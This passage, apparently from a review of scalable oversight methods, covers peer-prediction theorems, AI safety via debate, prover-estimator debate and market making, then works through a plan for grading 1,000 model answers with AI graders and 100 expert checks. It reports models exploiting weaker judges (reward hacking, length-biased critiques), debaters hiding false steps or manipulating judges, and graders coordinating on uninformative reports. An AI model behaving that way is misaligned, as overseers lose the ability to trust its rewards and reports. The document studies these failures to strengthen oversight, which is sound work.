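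The first result concerns "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. Under any mechanism that bases its payments on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret learners never settle on honesty. In the proof, the agents agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals. One of the theorems behind Peer Elicitation Games shows only that its models are no-regret learners, so that theorem can't establish honesty on its own.

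The second result is more encouraging. It applies to agents that choose among the four strategies based on how much each would have earned so far. As the leading strategy's lead grows, the agents become nearly certain to choose it. With probability 1, both agents eventually report honestly or both reverse their signals. Both outcomes pay the same, so agents with no initial preference should end up reversing their signals about half the time. A language model that already uses "correct" in its ordinary sense presumably starts closer to honest reporting.

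After a reader found a problem with the 2022 theorem, Feng and colleagues added a condition on how quickly the agents come to favour the leading strategy. They acknowledge that their simulations don't verify the theorem, because the simulated signals broke its assumptions.

The theorem's four strategies don't include reporting a cue such as length, so it doesn't rule out the bad outcome in the example. It also doesn't cover training a neural network, which keeps no running total for each strategy. The later convergence theorem for Peer Elicitation Games covers language models, but assumes they stay close to honesty throughout. A developer who wants to rely on either result should first measure how honest the graders are, which requires some trusted answers.

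### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. One model's gain is the other's loss, so unlike graders who report length, they can't both gain by coordinating.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible destination.

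In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions far beyond her own ability. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after about 30 steps the judge has to check only whether a single number is prime. Irving and colleagues also tried debate with a program as the judge, which had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like, which made the judge's job easier than it would be with written arguments.

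#### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater may be able to hide a false step. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which one without finding a factor, and that may be practically impossible.

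One solution, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), requires debaters to write out an argument in full, which gives up the advantage of short debates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead lets one debater express uncertainty. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and human judgment settles the last claim.

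Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

By the theorem, an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low with effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the individual claims rarely overturn the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. For a proof split into 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100. The method is therefore better suited to weighing a body of evidence than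 to checking a long chain of deductions.

The honest prover is guaranteed only a small reward, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a debate with d levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256 of a point, which might be hard to detect in training. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Like the theorems for peer prediction, the result describes equilibria but does not establish whether training will reach one.

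#### Recent experiments

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. Keeping accuracy high for longer is more useful than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

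The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words.

Human judges also benefited from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Talking to a single model that argued for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

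Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon or faulty logic. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, averaged over cases where it accused the culprit and cases where it accused an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates where the manipulation had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win would similarly select for effective manipulation.

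Elasky and colleagues found that a judge has to check the critic's points instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges checked claims much less often once a critic was involved. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit in the other pairings, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Debate needs a much more capable judge than peer prediction does. The judge has to follow an argument, recognise a good objection and resist rhetoric, whereas a small model that couldn't solve the problem can calculate a peer-prediction score. But peer prediction needs several graders with independent knowledge, while debate can work with two copies of the only model able to solve a problem, because the copies have opposite incentives. If both copies have the same blind spot, though, neither will point out the resulting errors.

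### Predicting what the judge will think

In market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, one model predicts the probability that a human judge will answer "yes" after reading a series of arguments. A second model supplies the arguments and is rewarded for how far each one moves the prediction, so an argument that moves it from 60% to 85% earns 0.25. The human then reads all the arguments and answers, and the logarithmic scoring rule rewards the first model for how well it predicted that answer. When no further argument can move the prediction, it should match what the human would think after reading everything relevant.

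If a false argument convinces the human and no later argument corrects it, the predictor earns the most reward by predicting the mistake. Polymarket traders are in a similar position when they bet on how UMA will rule. Training may also fail to converge. If the predictor always gave the right answer immediately, the second model would earn nothing, so it would have a reason to choose its arguments unpredictably, provided some of them could change the human's mind.

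In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version without training or a human judge. The same model played both roles and made at most ten predictions per question. On TruthfulQA, average accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points for GPT models, 6.1 for Qwen models and 5.0 for Llama models. One Llama model gained 17 points, while the other three gained about 1 on average. On questions about justice, the GPT models lost 1 point. Gho and colleagues assumed that both roles acted in good faith, so their results don't show how well the method would work with a model trained to mislead.

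### A worked example with 100 expert checks

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of a new model's 1,000 research answers are correct. She has one grader from each of three other model families and can get 100 expert checks. The following plan combines findings from separate studies and is untested as a whole.

She starts with the rubric, because voting can't settle an unclear question. Two experts independently grade the same five answers, which uses 10 checks. If they disagree, she finds out whether one of them made a mistake or the rubric allows both verdicts. If the rubric allows both, she fixes its wording before continuing.

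The three models then grade all 1,000 answers in separate sessions and state their confidence. They don't discuss the answers, because discussion didn't help Kota's models and lowered accuracy in *SLMJury*. She also adds meaningless filler to copies of 50 answers and has the models grade those, which doesn't require an expert. If the filler often changes their verdicts, the models are responding to length or style, and their agreement is weak evidence.

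Next, she sorts the answers by how much the graders agreed. Kota suggests accepting confident unanimous verdicts and sending the rest to people. If the answers divide as Kota's questions did, about 530 would go to people, far more than she can have checked. Accepting the other 470 unchecked would also miss errors that all three graders share. She therefore draws a random sample of 80 answers from all the groups for an expert to check. She draws it after the graders have finished, so their verdicts can't depend on which answers the expert will see. The last two columns show one possible result.

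| Graders' verdicts | Answers | Expert checks | Wrong verdicts found | Estimated wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and confident | 470 | 40 | 1 | 12 |
| Unanimous but less confident | 350 | 25 | 6 | 84 |
| Split | 180 | 15 | 6 | 72 |

She can use these estimates to correct the score. Suppose the majority accepted 700 answers, and the 168 estimated errors consist of 140 wrong answers it accepted and 28 right ones it rejected. The corrected number of right answers is 700 − 140 + 28 = 588, with a margin of error of roughly 80. If she had relied only on 80 randomly chosen expert checks, the margin would have been about 100. The AI graders give her a verdict on every answer, but they make the overall score only slightly more precise.

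Each expert records a verdict on an answer, then reads a model's critique of the answer and can revise the verdict. One critique of at most 150 words should provide most of the benefit of debate. The remaining 10 checks go to a second expert, who sees no critique and regrades answers on which the first expert changed her verdict. If the second expert usually agrees with the original verdicts, the critiques are probably misleading people.

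Errors among the confident unanimous verdicts are the most serious warning, because only the checks would have revealed them. Kota's models were wrong on about 2% of such questions. At that rate, three or more errors in 40 checks would happen less than 5% of the time, so finding three would be a good reason to stop trusting these verdicts. Even if the checks found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%, or some 34 wrong verdicts among the 470.

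The evaluator shouldn't give graders more weight for often matching the majority. *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction* (2019) points out that this would favour the graders best at predicting the majority. If she later uses the graders' verdicts to train a model, she needs new expert checks throughout training, because the model may learn to exploit the graders. Rising reward without a matching rise in expert-checked accuracy would suggest that it has.

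Some of the sampled answers may be too hard for the experts to judge. Replacing them with easier ones would make the estimate apply only to answers that people can check, so she should report them as unresolved. If 8 of the 80 are unresolved, she can report two scores, one counting all 8 as right and one counting all 8 as wrong.
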